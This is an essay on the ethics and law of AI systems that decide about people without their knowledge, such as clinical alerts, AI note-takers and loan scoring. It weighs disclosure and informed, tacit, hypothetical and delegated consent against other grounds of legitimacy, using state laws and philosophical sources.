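Some supporters of disclosure point to the risks of medical AI, such as poor performance in a new hospital. Hatherley thinks the hospital should fix an unsafe system or stop using it, and worries that hospitals and developers could use disclosure as a "buffer" against blame.

Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, develop this worry without rejecting disclosure altogether. They separate choices that depend on a patient's own values, such as whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before a therapy appointment, from conditions that a hospital sets for everyone, such as how it sterilises its operating theatres. An automated warning that a patient may be developing sepsis belongs to the second group, since normally neither she nor her doctor can opt out of it. Like Manson and O'Neill, they think a signature cannot release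 the hospital from its other duties, which here include safe and fair care.

They apply this to Cohen's observation that the legal duty to disclose is probably strongest when the doctor has no good reason to believe the AI's recommendation. A reasonable patient would want to know that. But if a doctor has credible reason to think a tool is faulty, the patient's permission does not make it acceptable to use. The patient cannot test the tool from her own case, just as a job applicant cannot test an AI screen, but the hospital could compare the tool's results with later diagnoses.

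Bridges (2024), in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that healthcare providers should tell patients, as part of informed consent, when they rely on AI that is likely to encode racial inequities. Hatherley would call this a double standard, because doctors do not warn patients about their own biases. Spector-Bagdady and London would say that hospitals should not use such a tool. They are right, but if a hospital does use one, keeping a Black patient uninformed does not help her. Until the hospital fixes the tool or stops using it, she has a claim to be told.

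### How patients react when told

Pew found that most Americans want to be told. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites a survey in which 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI.

Better evidence comes from comparing how often people consent when given different amounts of information. Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) carries an abstract in which the legal scholar Travis Gilly cites a finding about software that listens to an appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Consent fell by about a third, from 81.6% to 55.3%, when patients learned what the tool was, where the audio went and which companies had a commercial interest. They received these facts together, so the figures do not show how many objected to the AI and how many to the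 storage of the recording. This hardly matters for consent, since all three facts bear on what the patient is agreeing to.

Telling patients can also do harm. A 2025 *JAMA* paper by Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu cites evidence that patients found AI-drafted messages more empathetic than those doctors wrote, but rated the same messages significantly lower once they knew that AI had drafted them. A patient who refuses AI because of the label may end up with worse care. That is a reason to explain what the software is for and how well it works, but a poor reason to say nothing, since doctors let patients refuse good treatments every day.

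### Disclosure according to risk and choice

*Consent All the Way Down*, a critical commentary published by Stanford Law School, describes a proposal by Mello, Char and Xu that hospitals ask two questions about each AI tool. The first is how likely the tool is to cause physical harm, after allowing for the chance that a clinician catches its mistakes. The second is whether the patient could use the information, either by opting out or by acting differently. For example, a patient who knows that AI drafted an email may be quicker to question an odd sentence in it. Under the proposal, the hospital should ask for consent if both the risk of harm and the patient's ability to use the information are high. If only one is high, it should notify the patient, and if both are low, it need do neither.

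The commentary finds a weakness in the allowance for clinicians. Mello and colleagues concede that busy staff defer to software and miss its errors. The hospital would also judge its own tools, and the easiest conclusion would be that patients need no notice. In a 2025 survey that the commentary cites, only 8% of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. The commentary favours an intermediary that could judge the software and act for patients, but acknowledges that no such body yet exists in healthcare.

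*Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* (2023) disputes the view that patients can't consent to the use of a complex model because nobody can explain how it reaches its output. A patient needs to know what the system does in her care and how her doctor uses it, and the doctor can tell her this even if the system is opaque. The essay adds that her decision must remain voluntary. This seems right and answers the worry about opacity, but it doesn't help a patient whose doctor never mentions the system.

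Lorenzini, Shaw and colleagues (2023) add in *Machine Learning Applications in Healthcare and the Role of Informed Consent* that telling patients is difficult in practice, because appointments are short and many doctors don't understand the software well enough to answer questions about it. For now, they would excuse doctors who don't tell patients, but they want medicine to prepare for a consent requirement.

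### Three tools, and the law on each

These positions lead to different conclusions when applied to a note-taking tool, an alert that warns staff when a patient is deteriorating, and software that proposes a diagnosis for a doctor to review. Nobody in the dispute addressed all three, so the table extends their reasoning, assuming that patients can decline the note-taking and can get a diagnosis without the software.

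| Position | Note-taking tool | Deterioration alert | AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez | No duty, unless the notes steer the diagnosis | Tell, if it shapes treatment | Tell |
| Hatherley | Outside the argument | No duty | No duty |
| Spector-Bagdady and London | Test it, then ask | Test it; consent has no role | Test it, then ask |
| Mello and colleagues | Tell | Tell if errors are likely to get through | Tell, and ask if errors are likely to get through |

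The law is just as uneven. The United States has no comprehensive federal framework for medical AI, and states passed 33 laws on AI in healthcare in the first seven months of 2026, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026). Professional bodies have not filled the gap. A resolution for the American Medical Association's 2026 meeting would have the association press for oversight based on risk, level of automation and transparency, which would not settle what a doctor should tell a particular patient.

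The rules are clearest for AI note-taking tools. Since 22 June 2026, Rhode Island has required providers to tell patients when AI documents a visit and to review what it writes, according to Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026). Louisiana has required notice since 1 August. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) also lists new laws in Maine and Colorado that require therapists to get a client's consent before AI records or transcribes a session.

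Illinois did this first, in August 2025, and its law rules out burying a line about AI in a general intake form. Gilly points out that Texas has expressly approved that kind of line for its public hospitals. The Illinois law also exempts physicians, so, as Gilly notes, it covers a psychiatric nurse but not a psychiatrist. That exemption is hard to justify. A doctor can take notes by hand, so the patient has a real choice, and the figures on consent show that many patients would use it. TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules* includes a sample notice for doctors that presents the tool as opt-in.

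Consent is almost useless for the deterioration alert. A feverish patient at three in the morning cannot properly assess the software, and the ward cannot easily switch it off for her. She needs the hospital to have tested it. Two California laws that take effect on 1 January 2027 move in this direction, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. Developers must tell hospitals about the training data, the testing and any known risk of bias, and both developers and hospitals must take reasonable steps to reduce that bias. Hospitals must also take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement. However, Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that the governor vetoed a bill on protecting clinicians who override the software, so a nurse who thinks the alert is wrong may still worry about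 ignoring it.

Texas takes the opposite approach. Since 1 January 2026, the Texas Legislature (2025) has required a provider to give notice when AI is used "in relation to health care service or treatment", by the date of first treatment or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. That wording seems to cover the alert. But the Texas Legislature defined the notice as a disclosure to the patient that she "is interacting with" an AI system, which is an odd description of software that reads her chart. Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as applying where the patient interacts with the AI, so Texas doctors may well assume that the alert falls outside it.

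A duty to tell makes most sense in diagnosis, because the judgement is about one person, who can seek a second opinion. A second Texas law requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records it creates. Penalties run from $5,000 to $250,000 per violation. The law does not require the patient's agreement, so it is close to what Rodriguez proposes. Utah's rule is narrower. According to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), doctors there must disclose generative AI when a patient interacts with it in a high-risk exchange, such as one that gives medical advice. Joan never interacts with the software that marks her X-ray, so that rule would not require a Utah radiologist to mention it.

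### When there is no doctor

AI is beginning to handle some medical cases without a clinician between it and the patient. In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing AI that renews existing prescriptions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals before they reach a pharmacy, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then only 5–10% each month. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot, but the state refused, and in November doctors were still approving every request.

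Most of the reasons for letting doctors keep quiet about AI assume that a doctor is involved. Hatherley can treat software as one more source of advice because a clinician weighs it against everything else she knows. Mello and colleagues can excuse silence where a clinician is likely to catch the errors. These reasons don't apply to a lender whose software refuses Joan without human review, or to a social media company whose software ranks the posts in her feed, because no one weighs the software's output or checks it for errors. Gerke's exception for a patient who asks doesn't help Joan either, because she has no conversation in which to ask.

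The argument against relying on notices applies even more strongly to lending. A patient who hears that the software has marked a patch on her lung can tell her doctor that it is an old scar. A loan applicant who ticks a box to accept automated assessment gets no such chance to correct a mistake, so the lender has even more reason to find its software's mistakes before using it.

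## Does not knowing make consent impossible, or only weaker?

A loan applicant who ticks a box to accept automated assessment at least knows that software will assess her. Joan did not know this when she applied for her car loan, because the form mentioned an assessment but not software. Suppose also that the lender bought the software from another company, and that the software uses her shopping records and adjusts its rules every month as borrowers repay or default. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several ways someone in Joan's position might still count as having consented.

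Joan's decision to apply was still her own, despite her ignorance. Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, argues that ignorance and false belief leave a person's autonomy intact but can undermine her consent. On this view, Joan applied freely but may not have given the lender permission to let software judge her.

### No awareness, no consent

Stone and Mittelstadt would say she did not. They accept that consent can in principle make one party's power over another legitimate. If a person gives up some of her freedom because she thinks it serves her interests, the other party's power becomes an extension of that freedom. But her choice must be informed and voluntary. Someone who doesn't know about a system cannot make an informed choice about it, and Stone and Mittelstadt think the lack of voluntary choice is an even more serious obstacle.

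People can lack a reasonable alternative to an automated decision. A defendant has to accept the risk-assessment program used by the court that tries him. Borrowers cannot avoid scoring software if every lender uses it. The nearest school that admits pupils without an algorithm may be too far away. Poor and marginalised people have the fewest alternatives, so if only consent could make these systems legitimate, they would be the most likely to live under illegitimate ones. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best justify low-risk systems, where people can reasonably go without the service.

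They assume that lenders already have a legitimate power to set loan terms, so they do not think every lender needs fresh consent. They ask only about new powers, such as the power an outside company gains by designing the software. On their account, Joan's lender may still refuse her, but the software company needs some entitlement to its part in the refusal.

Consent may not require a reasonable alternative, since a patient with only one effective drug can still consent to taking it. One could reply that illness left the patient with one option, whereas the lenders removed Joan's other options by all adopting software. That may be a good reason to blame the lenders, but Joan could still understand the software and agree to it.

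The demand for awareness is harder to escape, and it applies to low-risk systems too. When the online shop charged Joan £30 extra for a washing machine, she could easily have gone elsewhere, but she didn't know she had a reason to. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* mentions people who refuse technology they can see, by carrying "analog bags" of things to do offline or going to gatherings without phones. Low stakes make refusal easy, but people still have to know there is something to refuse.

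### Silence and carrying on

John Locke argued that anyone who owns land in a country, or even travels on its roads, tacitly consents to obey its government. Tacit consent, which people give through silence or ordinary conduct, is common. Pomona College's notes on Locke give the example of someone who says "so we're agreed that we will meet back here next Tuesday". If nobody objects and then nobody turns up, the speaker has a right to be annoyed. Silence counts as agreement here because everyone knew the others would take it that way.

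Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that one might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. Like the sleeping man, Joan did not know what she was entering. If every lender uses similar software, she also has no easy way out, though going without a car is much less serious than drowning.

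In 1976, the philosopher A. John Simmons worked out when silence amounts to consent. In his example, the chairman of a board proposes moving next week's meeting from Thursday to Tuesday and asks for objections, and nobody speaks. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* lists the conditions. The members must know that the chairman is asking for their consent. They must have a definite period in which to object, and know how to object and when the period ends. Objecting must also be reasonably easy and must not harm them too much. Joan's lender fails the first condition, because it never told her that there was anything to object to.

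The lender could appeal to custom instead. A customer who orders a meal in a restaurant agrees to pay for it without saying so, and perhaps anyone who applies for a loan accepts whatever methods lenders ordinarily use. But the diner knows the custom, whereas most borrowers have not heard of software that assesses loans. The argument would be stronger if nearly everyone knew about the software, but it would still cover only the methods people expect, which probably do not include checking what Joan buys.

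Cíbik's *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy* (2022) drops Locke's appeal to residence and treats tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. This is more plausible for governments than for AI decisions people can't detect, because people can read about laws and protest against them. Nobody protests against an AI loan-screening system they have never heard of, so the absence of protest is no evidence of whether borrowers accept it.

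Perhaps Joan's signature is enough, whatever was in her mind. In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger (2019) argues that a person can consent through what she communicates, without intending to. Bolinger imagines that an operation is permissible only if the patient really wants it. Arnold asks Beth to operate on him, but she cannot see into his mind, and she will seriously wrong him if he is mistaken about what he wants, so a careful surgeon would refuse. People need consent to be observable so that others can rely on it.

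Joan's lender could say that it relied on her signature in the same way. This is probably its best argument, but Bolinger explicitly sets aside cases in which the person lacks crucial information. The reason for protecting Beth doesn't apply to the lender either. Beth can't tell what Arnold really wants, but the lender wrote the form and could easily have guessed what applicants would take "assess" to mean. According to *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, Raz counts behaviour as consent only if the person believes it will change what others may do. Joan believed she was permitting an assessment of some kind, so on Raz's definition she consented to something, but hardly to a program that reads her shopping records.

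### What people would have agreed to

The lender might admit that Joan never consented but argue that she would have if asked. Most applicants want a quick decision, and the software may be more accurate than a clerk. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this hypothetical consent and distinguishes it from actual consent, which people give expressly or tacitly. Doctors rely on something like it when they treat an unconscious patient as she would presumably want.

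The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but discovers on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court should not make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to that price on Monday. Similarly, Joan might have agreed to "software" before she learned about the shopping records, but that would not commit her to accepting it.

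It also matters what the imaginary Joan knows. Patients agreed to an AI note-taking tool less often once they learned more about it, so we can't say what Joan would have agreed to without first deciding what she would have been told. The lender could reply that it means a fully informed and reasonable Joan. But then it is arguing that the software is fair enough for such a person to accept, and as Dworkin pointed out, the fairness is the justification and the imaginary agreement adds nothing. Some philosophers think that reasons everyone could accept are enough to justify power, a view known as public reason. The lender's case also differs from the doctor's, because the doctor's patient cannot answer.

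### Permission for a whole kind of system

A new employee may agree that the IT department will sometimes send her fake phishing emails to see whether she clicks on the links. She has consented to the test, even though it only works if she can't tell which emails are fake. The voters in Velez and colleagues' study likewise knew that the chatbot might try to persuade them. A person can therefore consent to something she won't be able to detect when it happens, provided she knows in advance that it may happen. Stone and Mittelstadt are right that nobody can consent to a practice they don't know about, but a person can know about a practice without noticing each use of it.

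Permission given in advance is the most promising way to make consent compatible with hidden systems, but it depends on how broad the permission may be. If Joan, a loan applicant, let the lender decide "by any means", she would not learn anything that might make her refuse, but the lender cannot describe every calculation in advance. A reasonable limit is that the permission must mention whatever would make an ordinary applicant hesitate, and must not cover anything that would surprise her. The lender could write, "Software will score your application using your credit record and your shopping records, and no member of staff will check its decision." Permission to use "automated tools" would not be enough, because few people would guess that it included their shopping records.

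Medical researchers have faced the same difficulty with stored samples and data. *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent* (2025) grants that broad consent is efficient, but warns that it can undermine autonomy by telling people too little about future research. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) objects more generally that people normally consent to something specific that they can foresee and reverse, whereas an AI system trained on their data may keep producing things nobody foresaw.

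The objection is weaker against the scoring of Joan's own application than against later uses of it. The lender may use her application to train a program that judges other people, and it cannot easily remove her data if she changes her mind. The lender could limit her general permission to her own loan and ask separately about training. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* similarly proposes permission that people revise as the system changes.

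Even a well-drafted general permission could be worthless if the company steered people into giving it. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, argues that a decision shaped by hidden influence was never truly the user's own, so it "cannot be consent" however well informed the user is. This is too strict as a general rule, because almost every decision is affected by influences that people fail to notice. The argument is much more convincing when the company seeking permission secretly shapes the decision to give it. If the lender's chatbot talked Joan into ticking the box by playing down the use of her shopping records, the tick would be poor evidence of her permission even if the form mentioned them.

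### Letting software agree

Joan could also leave the decision to a program of her own. IEEE Computer Society's *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent* (2018) suggested automating consent, and Pasquale and Carter (2025) develop the idea for online contracts in *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*. They respond to Kar and Yu's proposal that courts stop enforcing privacy-policy boilerplate that nobody has really agreed to. Pasquale and Carter expect companies to rewrite their terms briefly and clearly, and expect consumers not to read those either. In one study, only 0.2% of people buying software opened the licence agreement for at least a second.

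They propose automated consumer agents. Joan would explain her preferences in a short interview, and the agent would then turn down any terms she disliked. They compare this to the "Five Wishes" form, on which Americans record the care they want at the end of their lives. The technology is plausible. Years before the current chatbots, a project called CLAUDETTE trained software on 50 consumer contracts, and it found 80% of the potentially unfair clauses. American law also allows for such agents. A model statute on electronic transactions recognises contracts made between two programs, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the terms.

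An agent of this kind would help Joan most by asking questions. She did not think to ask the lender about software, but the agent could ask every lender, every time. It could not, however, refuse something the lender concealed. If the form mentioned only an "assessment" and the lender did not answer the agent's questions truthfully, the agent would be as ignorant as Joan. She can leave the work of understanding the system to the agent, but the lender must still disclose the system to one of them.

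Pasquale and Carter worry more about whom the agents would serve. Technology companies could build agents that play down the risks of bad terms, and app stores could promote them above honest ones. Something similar happened with search engines, where advertisements became harder to tell from ordinary results. Pasquale and Carter consider remedies that include licensing agents, imposing a legal duty of loyalty on them, and having governments supply or subsidise them.

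A loyal agent could still make bargains that suit each customer but leave customers as a group worse off. Joan's agent might let a bank track her other apps in exchange for a small discount. If enough people did this, the bank would know a lot about all its customers, and the information would be worth far more than the discounts. As a starting point for discussion, Pasquale and Carter suggest making companies pay people at least 66% of the expected value of their data, or an equivalent royalty. They think agents are worth trying but second-best to strong data regulation, which they consider very unlikely at the federal level in America.

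The agent would itself be an AI system that shapes Joan's decisions, perhaps without her noticing, so she could not rely on it to consent to its own role. She would have to know whom it worked for and what she had told it to refuse, and be able to stop it. Stopping it may be harder than it sounds. Prindle Institute's *When You Withdraw Permission From an AI Agent, Who Has to Listen?* describes a hypothetical assistant that books a repair visit for an elderly neighbour. The neighbour changes her mind and the assistant cancels the task, but the order has already reached the contractor's system, which sends a reminder the next morning anyway.

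### A weak licence or proof of understanding

Privacy law scholars constantly deal with people who consent without understanding what they are agreeing to. Solove argues in *Murky Consent* (2024) that most consent to the use of personal data is a fiction. American companies usually post a privacy notice and treat everyone who keeps using the service as having agreed, although inaction "signifies nothing". The European Union requires a deliberate act such as ticking a box, but people cannot judge what algorithms will do with their data, and thousands of organisations ask for their consent.

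Solove would accept that the consent is fictional and give it less legal force. The consent would give a company only a weak licence to use the data, and regulators could declare the consent invalid at any time. The company would also owe people four duties: to obtain consent appropriately, not to thwart their reasonable expectations, to be loyal to them, and to avoid unreasonable risk. Joan's lender would probably be in breach even if she had ticked a box, since few people expect a lender to look at their shopping.

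One objection is that if the duties protect Joan whether or not she understood, pretending that she agreed adds nothing. Solove answers that without consent the government would have to decide which uses of data to allow, and that some people want to trade their data for discounts. This is a fair defence of letting people make the trade when they know about it, but Joan never learned that there was a trade to make. When the system is hidden, only the four duties protect her, and the lender should owe them without claiming that she consented.

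Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, objects to a different part of Solove's proposal, which would require stricter forms of consent where the risks are higher. Elvy finds it unclear what counts as high risk, and thinks any consent a company relies on should be valid, whatever the risk. For guidance, Elvy looks to contract cases such as *Sgouros v. TransUnion* (2016), in which a federal appeals court refused to presume that someone who clicks a box has notice of everything she would have had to scroll or follow a link to find. By that standard, Joan's lender could not rely on a linked page about its software.

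In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) argue that the law should stop accepting fictional consent. They would require "demonstrably informed consent", meaning that the company must produce reliable evidence that the person understood the terms that matter. Companies already test their staff in online ethics training, and the preliminary experiments they report suggest that the same technique would be affordable here. Joan's lender might explain its software, then ask her who will decide on her application and with what information. She could not submit the form until she had answered correctly, so the system would no longer be hidden from her.

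Corren (2023), in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets*, argues that consent shifts the burdens of gathering information, deciding, and living with bad results from companies to individuals, while appearing to empower them. Frischmann and Rajtmajer put the burden of proof on the company, but Joan would still have to read the explanation and answer the questions. That seems reasonable for a car loan, but unreasonable for each website she visits in an evening. The work involved might also discourage companies from asking for permissions they do not need.

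Deciding how to treat people who fail the test is harder. Stone and Mittelstadt expect that some of the public will always be unable or unwilling to understand these systems well enough to consent. The lender could give those applicants a real alternative by offering a human assessment, or it could deny them the loan because of a rule meant to protect them.

### Agreeing to a system that will change

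Even a perfect score on the lender's test would not tell Joan how the software will work in six months. Some AI systems change how they work over time, so nobody can know when they consent what they will turn out to have agreed to. Steinberg (2024), in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, calls this radical ignorance. But people also face radical ignorance in other situations where their consent seems valid. Steinberg's explanation is that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed where institutions protect people's autonomy. For example, a patient who cannot foresee everything about an operation can rely on professional licensing, hospital rules and her right to change her mind.

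Fyfe and Lanphier (2025), in *Autonomy Under Ignorance*, discuss Daniel Villiger's related argument about treatments that may transform the patient. Villiger argues that her consent is not necessarily invalid just because she cannot fully know beforehand what the result will be like.

The institutional approach could excuse too much. A lender could claim that applicants need to know very little because it has a complaints department. For the argument to work, the institution has to protect Joan's choices as well as her finances, for instance by telling her when the software changes and letting her withdraw her data. The argument also requires some initial awareness. The people in Steinberg's cases know they are accepting something when they accept a service's terms, but Joan did not know that any software was involved.

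In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2021) propose making up for what people cannot know beforehand by explaining it to them later. They analyse consent as a relation with four parts: A permits B to do something to A, under an explanation. Here A is Joan, B is the lender, the act is the scoring, and the explanation left out the software. A better form could mention the software, but its explanation could never be complete, because the software changes with new data. Kim and Routledge therefore treat a request for consent as an invitation to trust, much like a promise. The company shows that it deserves the trust by being ready to explain itself afterwards.

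They derive two rights from this. Anyone harmed or wronged by an algorithm may ask what happened and why. Anyone else whose data a company uses may ask for an update, to decide whether to keep trusting the company. Their example is Jamie Hansson, who applied for an Apple Card in 2019. Her husband received a credit limit 20 times higher than hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. When the couple complained, an Apple customer service representative blamed the algorithm. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination in 2021, but the couple could not have learned from the representative's answer whether there had been any.

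Kim and Routledge suggest what a useful answer would contain. Suppose that a program scores applicant *i* by adding up her characteristics, each multiplied by a weight:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

A general explanation would name the characteristics with the largest weights, β. An explanation of Joan's own result would name those with the largest products of weight and value, βx, called the impact. Taken literally, impact can mislead. Suppose the program adds 3 points for each year of credit history and subtracts 10 for a missed payment. Joan has two years of history, which add 6 points, and one missed payment, so the missed payment has the larger impact. But if a typical applicant has 12 years of history, worth 36 points, Joan's short history puts her 30 points behind, three times the effect of the missed payment. The lender should therefore explain her score by comparing it with a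 typical one.

One might object that an explanation given in March cannot supply permission that was missing in January. Kim and Routledge would answer that consent is a continuing process. A patient who let a surgeon remove tissue should be able to veto its later use in research, and an update would give Joan the same opportunity. This works well for a social media feed, which she can leave, and for the use of her application as training data. It does little for the loan decision itself, which is finished by the time anyone explains it, though the explanation can help her challenge the result or avoid that lender in future.

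Their argument also depends on the lender needing consent. They accept that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where an organisation may properly act without consent. If Manson and O'Neill are right that a lender may use a better calculator without asking, Joan would need another reason to demand an explanation, such as fair treatment, which Kim and Routledge also recognise. They also admit that explanations cannot fundamentally change companies whose business depends on surveillance and manipulation, although customers who learn about these practices can trust the companies less.

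### What better consent rules can fix

Levinson and Pozen doubt that any of this will be enough. They argue that American law has relied increasingly on consent over the past 50 years, while inequality, the complexity of digital markets and research on people's errors of judgement have made consent harder to believe in. They do not think consent was better in earlier periods, when the law treated a wife as having agreed to give up most of her legal rights by marrying. The crisis they describe is a loss of public faith in consent, which they infer from signs of discontent across many areas of law because they know of no polling on it.

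They describe four responses. Lawmakers can lower the standard for consent, abandon consent, strengthen the rules that protect it, or change the conditions in which people give it. Solove's weak licence resembles lowering the standard, though with duties attached, and Frischmann and Rajtmajer want to strengthen the rules. Levinson and Pozen doubt new rules because they leave the conditions unchanged. If Joan needs a car to get to work and every lender uses the same software, even an excellent consent form will only make her better informed about a system she has to accept.

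That is true, but hidden systems are an unusual case where a simple rule would help. One sentence on the form would tell Joan that software is involved. That would not give her another lender, but she could then ask for a human review, correct a mistake, or complain to her MP, none of which she has any reason to do now.

The views differ mainly in how much a person must know before she applies. Most hold that not knowing when a system is used, or exactly how it works, weakens her consent or is a gap the company can make up for. But only hypothetical consent and Solove's duties can work without her knowing whether such a system exists at all, and neither gives the lender Joan's actual permission.

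| View | What Joan must know before applying | What she may remain ignorant of |
|---|---|---|
| Stone and Mittelstadt | That software is used, enough about how it works to decide, the data behind it, how the lender uses it and the likely consequences | They specify nothing |
| Tacit consent | That her silence will count as agreement, and how and until when she can object | Details that would not surprise her |
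| Hypothetical consent | Nothing | Everything |
| General consent | That lenders use this kind of software, and any surprising feature of it | When it is working on her |
| Delegated consent | Whom her agent works for and what she has told it to refuse | The terms, if the lender discloses them to the agent |
| Solove | Very little | Most of it, since the lender's duties protect her |
| Frischmann and Rajtmajer | The terms that matter, with evidence that she understands them | Minor terms |
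| Steinberg | That she is accepting an AI system | How it will change, if institutions protect her choices |
| Kim and Routledge | That software is used, and roughly how | The reasons for her own result, until she asks |
| Levinson and Pozen | Enough to choose, but knowledge alone will not protect her | They set no threshold |

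## What else could make hidden AI decisions legitimate?

Joan's lender could stop claiming that she consented and argue that it never needed her consent. Tax offices bill people and police arrest suspects without asking for their consent. If these powers are legitimate, something other than the consent of the person affected must make them so, and it might also justify the use of AI systems that the person has never heard of.

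### Why deciding well is not enough

Stone and Mittelstadt take three questions about power from Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022): who is entitled to hold it, how they use it, and for what ends. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness all concern how an organisation uses its power. Stone and Mittelstadt think much writing on AI examines these qualities and then treats the question of who may decide as settled.

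Being better at making a decision does not give someone the right to make it. Suppose a woman invests skilfully while her friend loses his savings on risky shares. She would manage his money better than he does, but that doesn't entitle her to take it over. Similarly, a company isn't entitled to a say in who goes to jail just because its software predicts reoffending better than judges do. Having good aims doesn't give someone the right either. The government of apartheid South Africa was right to enforce the law against murder, but that did not make it legitimate.

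Some philosophers disagree and judge power by its results. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) cites Holm's view that when an algorithm helps decide which patients to refer, its legitimacy depends entirely on its accuracy and fairness. The example of the friend does not quite refute this, because it depends on the money being his, and Joan has no such claim to the lender's money. Who may decide therefore seems to matter most when an organisation coerces people, or takes over a decision that belonged to them or to the public.

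### Powers an organisation already has

Most organisations would say that they already have the power they need. Parliament has given the welfare office the job of deciding claims, and a lender may choose its borrowers. On this view, it should not matter whether a clerk or a program does the work. Himmelreich (2022) argues similarly in *Against “Democratizing AI”* that calls for broader public participation in governing AI rest on weak grounds, because they answer no demand for legitimation, and that they duplicate existing forms of governance. As Wielinga and Buijsman explain the argument, AI never has a pervasive impact by itself, because it always belongs to an institution that already has the relevant powers.

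Stone and Mittelstadt also exempt existing powers, but not powers that AI changes or expands, or those that an outside software company gains. Lazar illustrates such a company's influence with COMPAS, the risk program that American courts consult. The head of the company that makes it could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, an individual could do this only through the proper legislative and judicial processes. Wielinga and Buijsman add that social networks and search engines affect so many lives only because of their algorithms.

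These replies show that Himmelreich's argument does not cover every system, though it probably covers many. A useful test is whether anyone has gained influence. If Joan's lender wrote its own program and fed it the records its clerks used to read, probably nobody has, but if the lender bought the program from a company that decided which shopping habits should count against her, that company has gained influence.

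An organisation's existing authority may also be narrower than it thinks. From 2016, Australia's government used an automated system known as Robodebt to find people it had overpaid in benefits. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six, would appear to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight of her claim. The government had the power to recover overpayments but no authority to infer them this way, and it sent out thousands of debt notices. Lazar uses the case to argue that people must be able to find out which rule a system applies, since an explanation of Robodebt's decisions showed that it was using a rule it should not have used.

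### Reasons that everyone could accept

Public reason offers a different justification. John Rawls, its best-known defender, held that power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Since reasonable people disagree about religion and morality, the justification has to rest on widely shared beliefs, common sense and uncontroversial science. One can defend equal political rights this way, but not a rule based on one church's teaching.

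In 2018 Reuben Binns proposed applying this idea to algorithms. A bank might defend its scoring program by citing the program's past success, but a rejected applicant might not accept that a pattern in other people's behaviour is a good reason to refuse her. Binns would have them look for principles that both could accept. Neither side could simply insist on its own standards, so an applicant could not demand better treatment because of her religion.

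An organisation with a hidden system might welcome this approach, since a justification can be sound even if nobody has heard it. But Lazar objects that a sound justification shows only that the decision was acceptable, not that the organisation followed a proper procedure or had the authority to decide.

Stone and Mittelstadt also object that public reasons are too general to settle how to design a system. Their example is a program that predicts reoffending. Suppose a court uses one to decide which of 1,000 defendants to detain, and 300 of them would reoffend if released. With a low cut-off, the program flags 240 of the 300 who would reoffend and 210 of the 700 who would not. With a higher cut-off, it flags 150 of the 300 and 70 of the 700. Raising the cut-off therefore spares 140 people from wrongful detention but releases 90 more who will reoffend. People who agree about equality and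 the rule of law can still disagree about whether that is a good exchange, because they differ over how much harm detention does and how much risk a community should bear.

Stone and Mittelstadt allow exceptions for systems that are now part of society's basic structure, and for groups that share many beliefs, such as members of one profession. Public reason can also rule out some designs, such as a bail program that counts a defendant's religion against him, but someone still has to choose the cut-off from the options that remain.

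### What voters would have to know

When reasonable people disagree about a rule that will bind them all, they can vote on it. Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, points out that nobody asks bystanders to consent to the risk of being hit by a self-driving car. Sending a detailed consent form to everyone in America would be impractical, so Green wants society to decide together which of these risks to accept, and notes that elected officials already look after the public's interests in other fields.

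Stone and Mittelstadt base their case for democracy on equality instead. In their view, living with others always limits a person's freedom, and the real objection to power is that some people get to decide for others. They argue that voting reduces this inequality by giving every citizen equal influence over the rules. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) distinguish two defences of letting the people affected determine how AI should behave. It may produce better outcomes, or it may prevent illegitimate authority. Only the second defence works when experts would choose better.

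Citizens don't have to vote on technical questions. Stone and Mittelstadt compare AI with insurance, where legislators and regulators decide who may sell policies, how much capital an insurer needs and which kinds of discrimination are illegal, but don't set individual premiums. Legislators could likewise set limits for AI systems and leave experts to work within them.

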